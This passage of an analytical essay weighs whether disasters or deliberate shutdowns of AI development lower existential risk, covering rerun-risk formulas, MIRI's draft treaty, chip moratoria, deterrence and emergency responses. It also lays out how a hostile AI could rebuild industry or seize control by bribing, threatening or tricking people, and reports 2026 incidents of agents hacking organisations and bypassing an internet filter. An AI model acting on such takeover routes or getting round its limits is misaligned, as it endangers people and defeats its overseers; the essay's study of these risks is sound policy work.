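*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

With *p* and *q* both at 10%, *E* is 11.0%, hardly more than the 10.9% for a single possible rerun. *E* rises to 18% if *q* is 50% and to 53% if *q* is 90%. The average number of runs is 1/(1 − (1 − *p*)*q*), or about 1.1, 1.8 and 5.3 for these three values of *q*. Holding *p* constant is generous, because each run would use up more of the fuels and ores that are easy to reach.

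Under the same formula, reducing *p* by one percentage point lowers *E* by (1 − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much as reducing *q* by one point. If both are 10%, a one-point cut in *p*, the first-run risk, lowers *E* ten times as much. But a point of *p* and a point of *q* may not be equally hard to remove, and one reader suggested comparing proportional reductions. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%, a one-point cut in *p* lowers *E* 5.6 times as much as a one-point cut in *q*, but cutting *p* by a hundredth of its value lowers *E* only 1.1 times as much as cutting *q* by a hundredth of its value. Preventing setbacks therefore looks much better when proportional reductions are compared, provided setbacks are fairly likely to begin with.

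### A setback before advanced AI

No one has yet survived superintelligence, so a collapse in the near future would come before the first run and not after it. The arithmetic is then quite different. Without the disaster, people face *p*₁. With it, they face the chance *c* that the disaster is itself an existential catastrophe, and if it isn't, they face *p*₂ when AI finally arrives. The disaster lowers total risk only if

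*c* + (1 − *c*) · *p*₂ < *p*₁,

which is the same as *p*₂ < (*p*₁ − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The table shows how low the later risk would have to be.

| Existential risk from the disaster itself (*c*) | If *p*₁ is 5% | If *p*₁ is 10% | If *p*₁ is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | below 4.9% | below 9.9% | below 19.9% |
| 1% | below 4.0% | below 9.1% | below 19.2% |
| 3% | below 2.1% | below 7.2% | below 17.5% |
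| 10% | impossible | impossible | below 11.1% |

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could therefore believe that even a terrible disaster would lower existential risk. To reach the same conclusion, someone who puts *p*₁ at 5% would need to expect a big improvement the second time. The comparison considers only existential risk, so a disaster could satisfy the inequality and still kill billions of people.

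*c* varies greatly between disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a severe but recoverable disaster from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and the lasting loss of human influence over the future. It argues that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, since people live in many different places and circumstances. By this standard, *c* is close to zero for a blockade of Taiwan or the loss of a few hundred data centres. For a worldwide collapse it might be a few per cent, mostly because people might never rebuild.

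A delay can also raise existential risk, because dangers other than AI continue in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time, and examines whether superintelligence should arrive sooner or later to minimise it. Ord's estimates put the risk from the other dangers at about seven percentage points a century, or 0.7 points in ten years if spread evenly. If superintelligence would end these dangers, a ten-year delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.7 points to lower the total. If it wouldn't, people would face them with or without the delay, so the delay adds no risk from them.

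Whether a setback lowers total risk depends on how much of the first-run risk people have yet to face when the disaster happens. If this remaining risk is ρ, a setback helps only if *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*₂ is less than ρ. Today ρ equals *p*₁. If people had already got through half of a 10% first-run risk, ρ would be about 5%, and a disaster with a *c* of 1% would help only if the rerun risk, *p*₂, were below about 4%. Once the danger has passed, ρ is zero and any setback raises total risk. A collapse would therefore do the most harm just after people had learned to build powerful AI safely.

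### What would change the risk the second time

The four survival stories help show how *p*₂ could differ from *p*₁. If each again has a 50% chance of success, the first-run risk is 6.25%. If the setback comes after superintelligence, people already know that no scientific barrier prevents it, so only three stories remain and the risk is 12.5%. If the collapse has also destroyed most knowledge of AI safety, so that alignment and oversight each have only a 30% chance of success, the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24.5%. It falls to 14.7% if the survivors are also warier than their ancestors and have a 70% chance of agreeing on a ban. If the setback comes before superintelligence, a technical plateau is still possible, which halves the last two figures to about 12% and 7%.

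These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that losing safety knowledge would be so harmful because it weakens two layers at once. Grossi (2025) criticises simple "linear" models of this kind in *What are the odds?*, arguing that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers make destruction more probable than it first seems.

#### Safety knowledge

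MacAskill expects a society that has lost a century of technology to lose most of its AI safety knowledge too, unless people prepare for this. Much of that knowledge is tacit, such as which training methods worked, how to interpret a model's odd behaviour, and what researchers tried without success. Many people can farm or repair an engine, so those skills would probably survive, but very few people work on AI safety. If a collapse killed 90–99% of people, it would almost certainly kill most of these researchers, and the rest would be focused on surviving.

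Several readers thought he was too pessimistic. One argued that a recovering society would make huge efforts to understand its predecessor, both out of curiosity and because knowing in advance which technologies would succeed could make people rich. People would also know that the old civilisation had built something like human-level AI, so governments might take it seriously much earlier. But investors would know that AI had been profitable and might pour money into it as soon as they could, leaving less time for caution than there is today.

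Another reader suggested asking how much safety knowledge survives compared with knowledge of how to build AI. Losing both might be less dangerous than losing only the safety knowledge. People might well preserve a short book on how to build AI because it was valuable, but the judgement of a few hundred safety researchers is much harder to write down. But the same reader later wondered whether a society that already knew how to build AI might do useful safety research sooner.

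The effect on risk also depends on whether people could rediscover the alignment methods they had lost. Some of these methods are similar to those that make AI capable. For example, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, both to improve a model's abilities and to make it behave as people prefer. If such methods are enough, any society able to build powerful AI will also be able to align it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they are enough, since learning from people's approval doesn't ensure that a system's goals carry over to new situations. If they are right, a society rebuilding AI would need safety ideas that nobody has today, so a collapse before advanced AI would destroy little of what is needed.

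#### Institutions and values

MacAskill believes that society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If so, a second attempt would probably be closer to average, and *p*₂ would be higher than *p*₁. People who think the present race between companies and states is unusually reckless should instead expect *p*₂ to be lower. Much of the disagreement about rerun risk is over whether the current attempt is better or worse than average, which is hard to judge because we can observe only one civilisation.

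Survivors of a disaster might be more careful afterwards, but MacAskill is sceptical. He doubts that the 1918 flu pandemic made people readier for Covid-19. One of his readers disagreed, pointing out how quickly scientists developed vaccines. Even if survivors are more careful, they may guard against whatever caused the disaster rather than against AI. Survivors of a nuclear war, for example, would have strong reasons to fear nuclear weapons but no particular reason to fear AI.

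One major reason Open Philanthropy has given for its interest in severe catastrophes is that they might change humanity's long-term path. MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who has also written on recovery from catastrophe, expect a change for the worse. They think a catastrophe could wipe out existing democracies or weaken them against authoritarian rivals. MacAskill also argues that survivors would be less trusting and cooperative, and that a world starting over would probably be less democratic than today's. These changes would make it harder to agree on limits to AI. They could also affect the purposes AI serves, because a group that builds superintelligence while its values are still shaped by years of fighting over food might make those values permanent.

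One critic finds this view too confident and thinks democracies would probably survive a nuclear winter better than other states. The critic had the AI model Claude list 74 major historical civilisations and score how democratic each was, then checked the doubtful cases by hand. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times: in Greece, in India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala, in present-day Mexico. If each new society had a 4 in 74 chance of inventing democracy, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 36 would do so. The critic admits this is weak evidence, and one democracy among 36 states would have limited influence over AI. The critic still expects a somewhat less democratic world than today's, because today's is so unusual.

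A selection effect also gives reason to expect the successor to be worse. A worldwide war is less likely under a single world government than among many independent states, so a civilisation that destroyed itself in such a war was probably more decentralised, and perhaps more liberal, than the average civilisation at that stage. Starting again at random would on average produce a less liberal one. This would not necessarily raise the risk from AI, because a single government could also stop an AI race more easily than fifty could.

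#### Chance and ignorance

Simon Goldstein, one of the three philosophers behind the survival stories, raised a different problem for MacAskill's model. He argued that whether alignment succeeds may be a fixed fact that nobody yet knows, rather than a matter of chance on each attempt. Perhaps enough data always makes it possible to align an AI system, or perhaps it never does. Alignment would then be like a coin with two heads or two tails, which always lands the same way, though people who haven't seen its sides can't predict the result. A civilisation that had succeeded once would succeed again, and this part of the rerun risk would be zero however frightening the first run had been.

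MacAskill accepts the point, and another reader added that many risks lie between the two extremes. The idea can be put into a formula. Suppose that each run carries the same true risk, but people don't know what it is. Their beliefs about it have an average of *p*₁ and a variance of *v*. Surviving the first run is evidence that the true risk is low, so the expected risk of a rerun is

*p*₂ = *p*₁ − *v*/(1 − *p*₁).

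| Beliefs about the true risk | *p*₁ | *p*₂ after surviving once |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% likely to be 2%, 20% likely to be 42% | 10% | 7.2% |
| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 10% | 0% |

This discount applies only to people who have already survived advanced AI. If a collapse comes first, nobody has faced the risk yet, and the collapse only postpones it. A purely unknown risk would be just as large afterwards. Goldstein's argument implies that a setback after superintelligence is less worrying than MacAskill's formula suggests, but it gives no reason to think that an earlier setback would help.

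The argument also assumes that the underlying chance of success is the same both times. A later society might build AI on different principles, train it on much less human writing, or be in a greater hurry, which would make the first success weaker evidence that the second attempt would succeed. MacAskill thinks surviving engineered pandemics is more a matter of chance than surviving AI misalignment, so surviving a pandemic once gives less reassurance about the next time.

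### Setbacks of ten years

MacAskill's threshold of a century excludes nearly all the disasters that people have tried to forecast. One reader suggested that losing even ten years could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that setbacks of this size are more likely than century-long ones. These shorter setbacks could add just as much risk in total. For example, a 50% chance of a setback, with a 2% risk from repeating the period, adds as much risk as a 10% chance of a setback with a 10% risk from repeating it. Another reader proposed dropping the number of years and asking whether the disaster destroys every aligned superintelligence, because only then would people have to solve alignment again.

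Losing knowledge is a minor concern in a short setback before advanced AI. If chip production stopped for ten years, AI would arrive roughly six to ten years late, and nearly everyone who works on it would still be alive. The effect on risk would depend on how they used the time. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% now, safety research removes 3% of the remaining risk each year, and the delay is eight years. The risk from AI falls to 10% × 0.97⁸, or 7.8%. Other dangers add about 0.6 percentage points over eight years at Ord's rate, so total risk still falls, to about 8.4%. But if the chips then came back quickly and the sudden jump in capability made AI a quarter more dangerous, the risk from AI would be 9.8% and the total would be about 10.4%, slightly higher than at the start.

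Even the 3% figure may be too optimistic. Safety researchers test their methods on advanced models, so a shortage of chips would slow their work too. If a war caused the shortage, it would also leave governments less willing to cooperate, and perhaps more eager to use AI against each other.

People who expect every survival story to fail have a simpler reason to welcome a delay. Cappelen and colleagues note that if AI is going to destroy humanity whatever anyone does, it is better that it happens later. An eight-year delay would give everyone who survived the infrastructure collapse eight more years, even though it would leave existential risk unchanged.

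### Whether a hostile AI would need human industry

A hostile AI might cause a collapse itself, or a disaster might strike while it was trying to take over. In both cases, the effect on the AI depends on whether it needs the same power stations and factories as people do. If it does, an attack that wrecked human industry would cripple the AI too.

One participant in an online debate argued that power grids would fail within days of a collapse in trade and maintenance, and that the robots and chips that depend on modern industry would stop working within weeks or months. With so little computing power left and few easily reached resources, AI systems might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild an industrial economy. A hostile AI would therefore have to automate most of the economy before it could do without people, which would give them time to notice what was happening. In the meantime,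 copies that had escaped from their developer's data centres could do little by themselves.

The opposing participant asked the sceptic to imagine that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel, and it controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also repair one another and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last for 30 years, and chips could work for decades if kept cool and clean. The copies would eventually need to make new chips, which they could do with electron-beam machines. These draw finer patterns than ASML's EUV machines and are far easier to build. They are so slow that human companies would never use them for mass production, but an AI with no competitors could build millions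 of them.

The sceptic first replied that the power would run out within two weeks, then realised that the imagined AI wasn't connected to the grid. Given that assumption, the sceptic agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The remaining dispute was over how realistic the assumptions are, especially the assumptions that a very capable AI can run on one chip and that robots can replace themselves.

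Today's AI doesn't meet the first condition. One copy of a trillion-parameter model on H100s needs about 45 kilowatts continuously. A 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 80 watts on average, so the model would need more than 550 panels and a large set of batteries. Future systems could be much more efficient, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows when or whether they will be. The supply of old chips would be less of a problem. Even if chips failed at a constant rate of 25% a year, about 0.7% (e^(−0.25 × 20)) of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would still work after 20 years. That is at least 80,000 chips, enough for 80,000 copies of an AI that needs one chip, or about 2,500 copies of one that needs 32.

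Robots seem to be the harder condition to meet. If a robot works for *L* years and helps to build *b* new ones each year, the number of robots grows only if *bL* is greater than 1. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal while a person controls them remotely. Building another robot from scrap is much harder and requires making or finding motors, gears and sensors that fit together. Until robots can do this, the sceptic is right that an AI which destroyed human industry would survive only for a limited time.

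But a hostile AI would not need to destroy industry first. The sceptic's opponent expected it to earn or steal money, break into computer systems and then hire, bribe, threaten or trick people into doing what it wanted. He compared it to Stalin, who took control of a country that other people kept running. The sceptic also thought a successful takeover would probably look much like this. The AI would keep the factories open until robots could replace the workers, so its dependence on human industry would delay the danger but not remove it.

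A shortage of chips could still limit the number of AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to threaten humanity, because millions of systems with roughly human abilities might come to control much of the economy and many weapons. If each system needed 32 H100s to itself, a million systems would need 32 million, more than the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The requirement would be lower in practice, because one copy can work on many tasks at once. A supply setback would slow this route to catastrophe even if it didn't make each system less capable.

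A disaster's effect on the balance of power between people and AI would depend on when it happened. As long as people maintain the power stations, fabs and data centres, a pandemic that emptied them of workers would weaken AI along with everything else. Once robots could do that work, the same pandemic would leave the machines running and kill many of the people who might have resisted a hostile AI.

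## Deliberate shutdown compared with accidental setback

People could also stop advanced AI on purpose, while the power stations, fabs and data centres still work. A deliberate shutdown could target the most dangerous AI work and leave the rest of society alone, which no disaster can do. But somebody would have to start it and then maintain it.

### A treaty to cap training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published an unusually detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

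The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025.

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) to a declared site. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone who hid a cluster just below the size limit could therefore break the training ban only very slowly.

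Under the draft, people could keep using the AI they already have. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and many of their developers had published the weights, so the draft bans only extensive retraining of these models. It also allows exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, because the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do in two and a half years what 16 can do today (16/3^2.5 ≈ 1), and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, which alone saved about as much computation as two average years of progress.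 Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the coalition would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to check their work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their proposed treaty. The world would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and investors would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers of surveillance. The largest obstacle is that neither superpower wanted such a treaty when the paper was written. A halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

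Scher and colleagues also considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips still existed, it could move much faster. At the speed assumed above, a site with a million H100s could do about 600 times the permitted amount of training in a week. They chose to keep the chips anyway, because people could then go on using today's AI and governments would be more likely to sign.

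The treaty has no end date, and a country can leave with 12 months' notice. During those months it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still act against it afterwards, with force as a last resort. It seems very unlikely that the United States or China would hand over its data centres when leaving. In practice, the treaty would probably last only as long as both of them wanted it to.

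### Pausing chip production

A simpler plan is to stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on new AI compute. This avoids the hardest part of checking an AI treaty, which is finding out what existing chips are being used for. Advanced fabs are few, huge and fragile, and rival states could use satellite images or electricity consumption to confirm that one had closed.

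Barnett and colleagues also graded 35 measures that governments might use in a halt. They thought 15 faced no technical hurdle, including tracking chip shipments and shutting down fabs in a way that others can verify. Another 12 needed significant work. The remaining eight, including secure chip features that would let inspectors monitor a chip remotely, lacked even working prototypes.

The moratorium is the proposal most like a supply setback, since existing chips keep running and no new ones arrive. But the fabs, machines and engineers stay in place, which makes a moratorium far less destructive and much easier to reverse, at least until the engineers retire or find other work.

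Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on research or existing chips. That seems optimistic now that manufacturers have sold at least 20 million H100-equivalents. Suppose dangerous AI needs 100 times today's effective compute. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they alone would provide that increase in about four years. For the delay to last 20 years, methods could improve by no more than about 26% a year.

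Closing whole fabs would also be a blunt measure, because most of their advanced wafers go into products other than AI chips. Closing only the advanced packaging lines, which mostly serve AI chip designers, might be more precise.

### Deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect a voluntary halt to succeed. Many proposals would have countries pause once AI shows a dangerous ability, such as hacking, but militaries want those abilities. Without a way to verify a pause, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

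One argument is that the threat of sabotage can restrain states in a way that a promise can't. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage any rush to build superintelligence, none has much to gain from trying, and the resulting stalemate could postpone superintelligence without a treaty. Burying a data centre wouldn't offer much protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

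To keep such a stalemate stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance what would provoke a response, build large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify those data centres. They also recommend inspections, so that a nervous rival can tell a superintelligence project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

Their criticism applies more to a voluntary pause than to MIRI's draft treaty, which includes inspections and, ultimately, the threat of force. The two plans differ mainly in how much AI development they would stop. The treaty would freeze progress in general, while deterrence applies only to projects that a rival notices and considers intolerable. Under deterrence, AI could keep improving for years just below that level.

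Deterrence could also fail badly. If an attack on one data centre grew into a war that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, a failed attempt at deliberate shutdown would have caused an accidental setback.

### Emergency options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways governments could respond to a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. These are an electromagnetic pulse from high above the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that fights the hostile one. Vermeer chose them because a government might in principle carry them out quickly and without help from others.

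Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that none of the three options is reliable and that each would be very hard to carry out and could cause catastrophic collateral damage. The pulse is the same kind of event that could cause an accidental setback, and people would suffer just as much from losing power or water if their government had cut it off deliberately. An internet shutdown might stop an AI from spreading further, but copies on machines that still had power could keep running.

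Barnett and colleagues similarly conclude that an AI confined to data centres is fairly simple to switch off. Once it has spread to many personal computers, finding every copy could be practically impossible, and it is unclear whether any shutdown would work. An emergency shutdown is therefore most likely to work while the AI is still in a few known places.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

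| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards |

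OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted.

The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to an agent that got around a filter on internet access during a training run and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming training and said it would do so only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within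 its authorised limits in tests.

These shutdowns were very mild. Even if OpenAI had stopped everything for two weeks, it would have missed only about an 11% increase in effective compute, at a growth rate of fifteenfold a year. The drone strikes on Yandex kept two of its supercomputers idle for more than two weeks. The September pause could matter more if it lasts, but OpenAI's competitors did not pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

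The pauses show that a developer can stop some kinds of training without disrupting its customers. But a voluntary commitment can be weak. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

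Governments moved slightly closer to cooperation in September, when the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a series of talks on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest working towards their proposed treaty in stages, starting with trust-building measures like these. But President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", and the agreement he signed with six technology companies that month was voluntary.

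### How an accident could lead to a ban

Many people who want a ban expect it to require a warning shot, an AI accident that persuades people to restrict AI. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident could both convince governments that the danger is real and give them something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the specific ability that caused the harm.

They think three features of an accident matter. One is its size. Small accidents are likely but persuade few people, while huge ones would persuade almost everyone but are much less likely. Suppose a small accident has a 50% chance of happening and a 2% chance of leading to a ban if it does, while for a large one the chances are 5% and 40%. The small accident then adds a 1% chance of a ban and the large one 2%.

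AI also has to be the clear cause, because people will be tempted to blame human error. And the accident must have no easy fix. If engineers can remove the feature that caused it, developers will do that and carry on.

AI clearly carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack was small and looked preventable with better containment. The response was a few weeks of pauses and promises of stronger safeguards, which is roughly what we would expect if Cappelen and colleagues are right.

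Their historical examples are airships and nuclear power. The Hindenburg, a German airship, burned in 1937, and the disaster ended the development of airships. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which injured nobody, Americans stopped building new nuclear plants from scratch. (Companies did finish plants that were already under construction, and two new reactors opened at an existing site in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.)

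Both technologies are doubtful precedents for AI because they had good substitutes. Passengers could take aeroplanes, and utilities could burn coal and gas. By contrast, Cappelen and colleagues mention that governments have banned neither cars nor most of the machines that pollute, even though cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills roughly seven million. They also note that no accident has held back a technology for anything like the thousands of years they have in mind.

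Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that mass unemployment from automation might be a more realistic trigger. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they knew of no good case in which labour unrest had led to a permanent ban. Unrest usually brings only delays, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States would also have little influence over policy in China, and AI becomes harder to give up as an economy depends on it more.

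#### Risks that build up slowly

Vredenburgh doubts that accidents would give enough warning, because some risks build up gradually as institutions come to depend on AI and on one another. She compares this to banking before a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash for years, but any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures caused no alarm and regulators did not tighten the rules. By the time the system reached its tipping point, it was too fragile. A society could become dangerously dependent on AI in the same way, without an accident large enough to bring about a ban.

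She also doubts that caution alone would lead to one. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But each new AI system adds only a little risk, so a government that judges systems one at a time may approve every one, even if it would have rejected them as a package.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but reply that a careful government would also consider how this year's choices affect later ones, since each year of development makes AI harder to abandon. At some point the accumulated risk would be too high by any reasonable standard, even if nobody could say exactly when. That explains what governments ought to do, but it gives little reason to think they would notice in time.

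#### Using the victims

Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds. A regulator who wants a ban but lacks the political support for it might keep safety rules weak, hoping that an accident will change people's minds. This would treat the victims as a mere means to other people's safety, which many moral theories forbid. A regulator who kept the rules weak only to promote economic growth would not be using anyone in this way. But then nobody would be trying to bring about a useful accident, and humanity's survival would depend on luck.

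Cappelen and colleagues proposed that safety advocates prepare to make use of accidents, so that each one is more likely to lead to a ban. In their example, a safety system saves a small city from a powerful AI in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody stops the research, and ten years later a stronger AI evades the safety system and destroys humanity. In their reply to Sterri and Skjelbred, they stress that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them. They want more effort to go into turning accidents that do happen into effective policy.

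This answer works well for campaigners, who can prepare a draft treaty without making anyone less safe, but it is less convincing for regulators. In their original paper, Cappelen and colleagues also wrote that people who take their approach seriously may have reason to prefer holding developers liable for accidents over licensing them in advance, partly because licensing prevents more accidents. They say that someone "allows" an accident, in the morally relevant sense, when they know how to prevent it and would normally be expected to help, which describes a safety regulator fairly well.

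### Shutdown and setback side by side

The table separates shutdowns by agreement from shutdowns by force, because their costs are so different.

| | Shutdown by agreement | Shutdown by force | Accidental setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Permission to train larger models, or new AI chips | One project, up to a region's power or the internet | Power, data centres, fabs or the skills behind them |
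| Selectivity | High | High for sabotage, very low for emergency measures | Low |
| Human cost | Lost benefits and profits, more surveillance | From almost none to the deaths of a major war | From a few deaths to billions |
| Who decides | Governments, or developers for their own work | One government or a few | Nobody, or people with other aims |
| Enforcement | Constant | Repeated threats or attacks | None |
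| What ends it | A decision, a withdrawal or successful cheating | Rebuilding, or a loss of will to repeat it | Industrial recovery |
| Safety research | Continues, mostly on existing or smaller models | Continues after sabotage, but not in a wide blackout | Slows with the shortage of chips, stops in a collapse |

Unlike a deliberate shutdown, an accidental setback requires no agreement. A war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs would deprive every AI developer of chips, including those in countries that would never have signed a treaty. No developer could cheat, because none would have the chips to do it. But the delay would last only until the industry recovered, and nobody could extend it on the grounds that AI was still unsafe. The fabs might reopen after four years even if researchers had made no progress on alignment.

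A shutdown by agreement can last as long as the danger does, and people keep their hospitals, power and trade. Its weakness is that the means of breaking it also survive. Suppose a treaty depends on *n* countries, and each has an independent chance *p* of abandoning it in any year. The chance that it lasts *T* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

If *p* is 2% and only the United States and China matter, the treaty has a 45% chance of lasting 20 years. If ten countries could each wreck it, the chance falls below 2%. These figures overstate the fragility of a well-designed treaty, because the remaining members might persuade or force a country that leaves to stop. Even so, the risk of a country leaving is why strict terms for those that do, like the terms in the MIRI draft, would matter.

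An accidental setback does great harm for the time it gains. A war over Taiwan that stopped most chip production for ten years would cost trillions of dollars and kill many people. A ten-year treaty could delay AI by a similar amount without the deaths. Safety researchers could also use the time better under a treaty, because they would still have working computers and existing models to study.

### How each one ends

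Either kind of halt can leave a compute overhang, in which methods improve while access to chips is limited, and AI capability then jumps when more chips become available. The jump could be more sudden after a deliberate shutdown, because governments can repeal a law in a day, whereas a fab takes years to rebuild.

The MIRI draft would let chip production continue as long as the new chips went to monitored sites. At the rate of late 2025, five more years of production would add about 90 million H100-equivalents to the 20 million already sold. If the treaty then broke down, developers could start training on far more hardware than they had before it. A moratorium on chip production would avoid this, because the fabs would need time to expand again.

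The ban on research is meant to limit the other half of the overhang. If methods went on improving threefold a year for ten years, the same chips would do the work of about 59,000 times as many. If the ban held progress to 10% a year, the factor would be only 2.6. (Both figures are illustrations, and a threefold pace would hardly continue for ten years if nobody could test new methods at scale.)

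An orderly end to the shutdown would also help. The coalition could raise the training limit tenfold each year, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations over three years, and test the resulting models before each further increase. It could not do this if the treaty ended because one side caught the other cheating, since both would then have strong reason to train the largest model they could.

An accidental setback caused by a long power cut can end almost as abruptly as a deliberate shutdown does when its treaty is broken. If people have to rebuild fabs, compute returns more slowly, so governments have some time to decide how to use it.

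### Whether a ban could follow a setback

The years when fabs are out of action might be a good time to agree on a ban. The AI industry would have less money for lobbying, and people would be used to managing without new models. Enforcement would also be easier, because a country that wanted to cheat would have to use old chips or rebuild a fab that satellites could see. This would give other countries some of the warning time that Scher and colleagues' proposal gives up by keeping the chips. Governments could make inspections a condition for every new fab and lithography machine.

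Inspectors would still have to find the old chips. If 9% failed each year, more than 60% would still work after five years, and owners would have more reason to hide them because they could not buy replacements. Once the fabs reopened, the ban would depend on compliance, like any other treaty.

The greater difficulty is that most accidental setbacks would not motivate people to address AI risk. Because AI would not have caused these setbacks, they would not serve as warning shots, and people would guard against the next solar storm or war instead.

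Diplomacy tends to be hardest after the setbacks that would help a ban most. A solar storm would not necessarily turn the United States and China against each other, but it would do little damage to chips and fabs, so the opportunity for a ban might pass within months. A war over Taiwan could stop most chip production for years, but it would make enemies of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

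If an AI system brought down a power grid or started a war, the event would be both a setback and a warning shot, and people could hardly overlook its cause. Even then, some would blame the grid's weak security or the armed forces' choice of software.

After a collapse, a ban would have to survive as a law or taboo for as long as it took to rebuild industry, perhaps centuries. Rodriguez knows of no universal ban on a technology that had no working substitute. People without chips might easily keep such a taboo, because they would give up nothing until someone could break it.

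A ban that outlasts a supply setback by some years is more plausible, and the Washington Naval Treaty is a partial precedent. Five naval powers signed it in 1922, just over three years after the First World War, agreeing to limit the size of their fleets and scrap dozens of large warships. All five had fought on the winning side, which made agreement easier than it would be between recent enemies. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.
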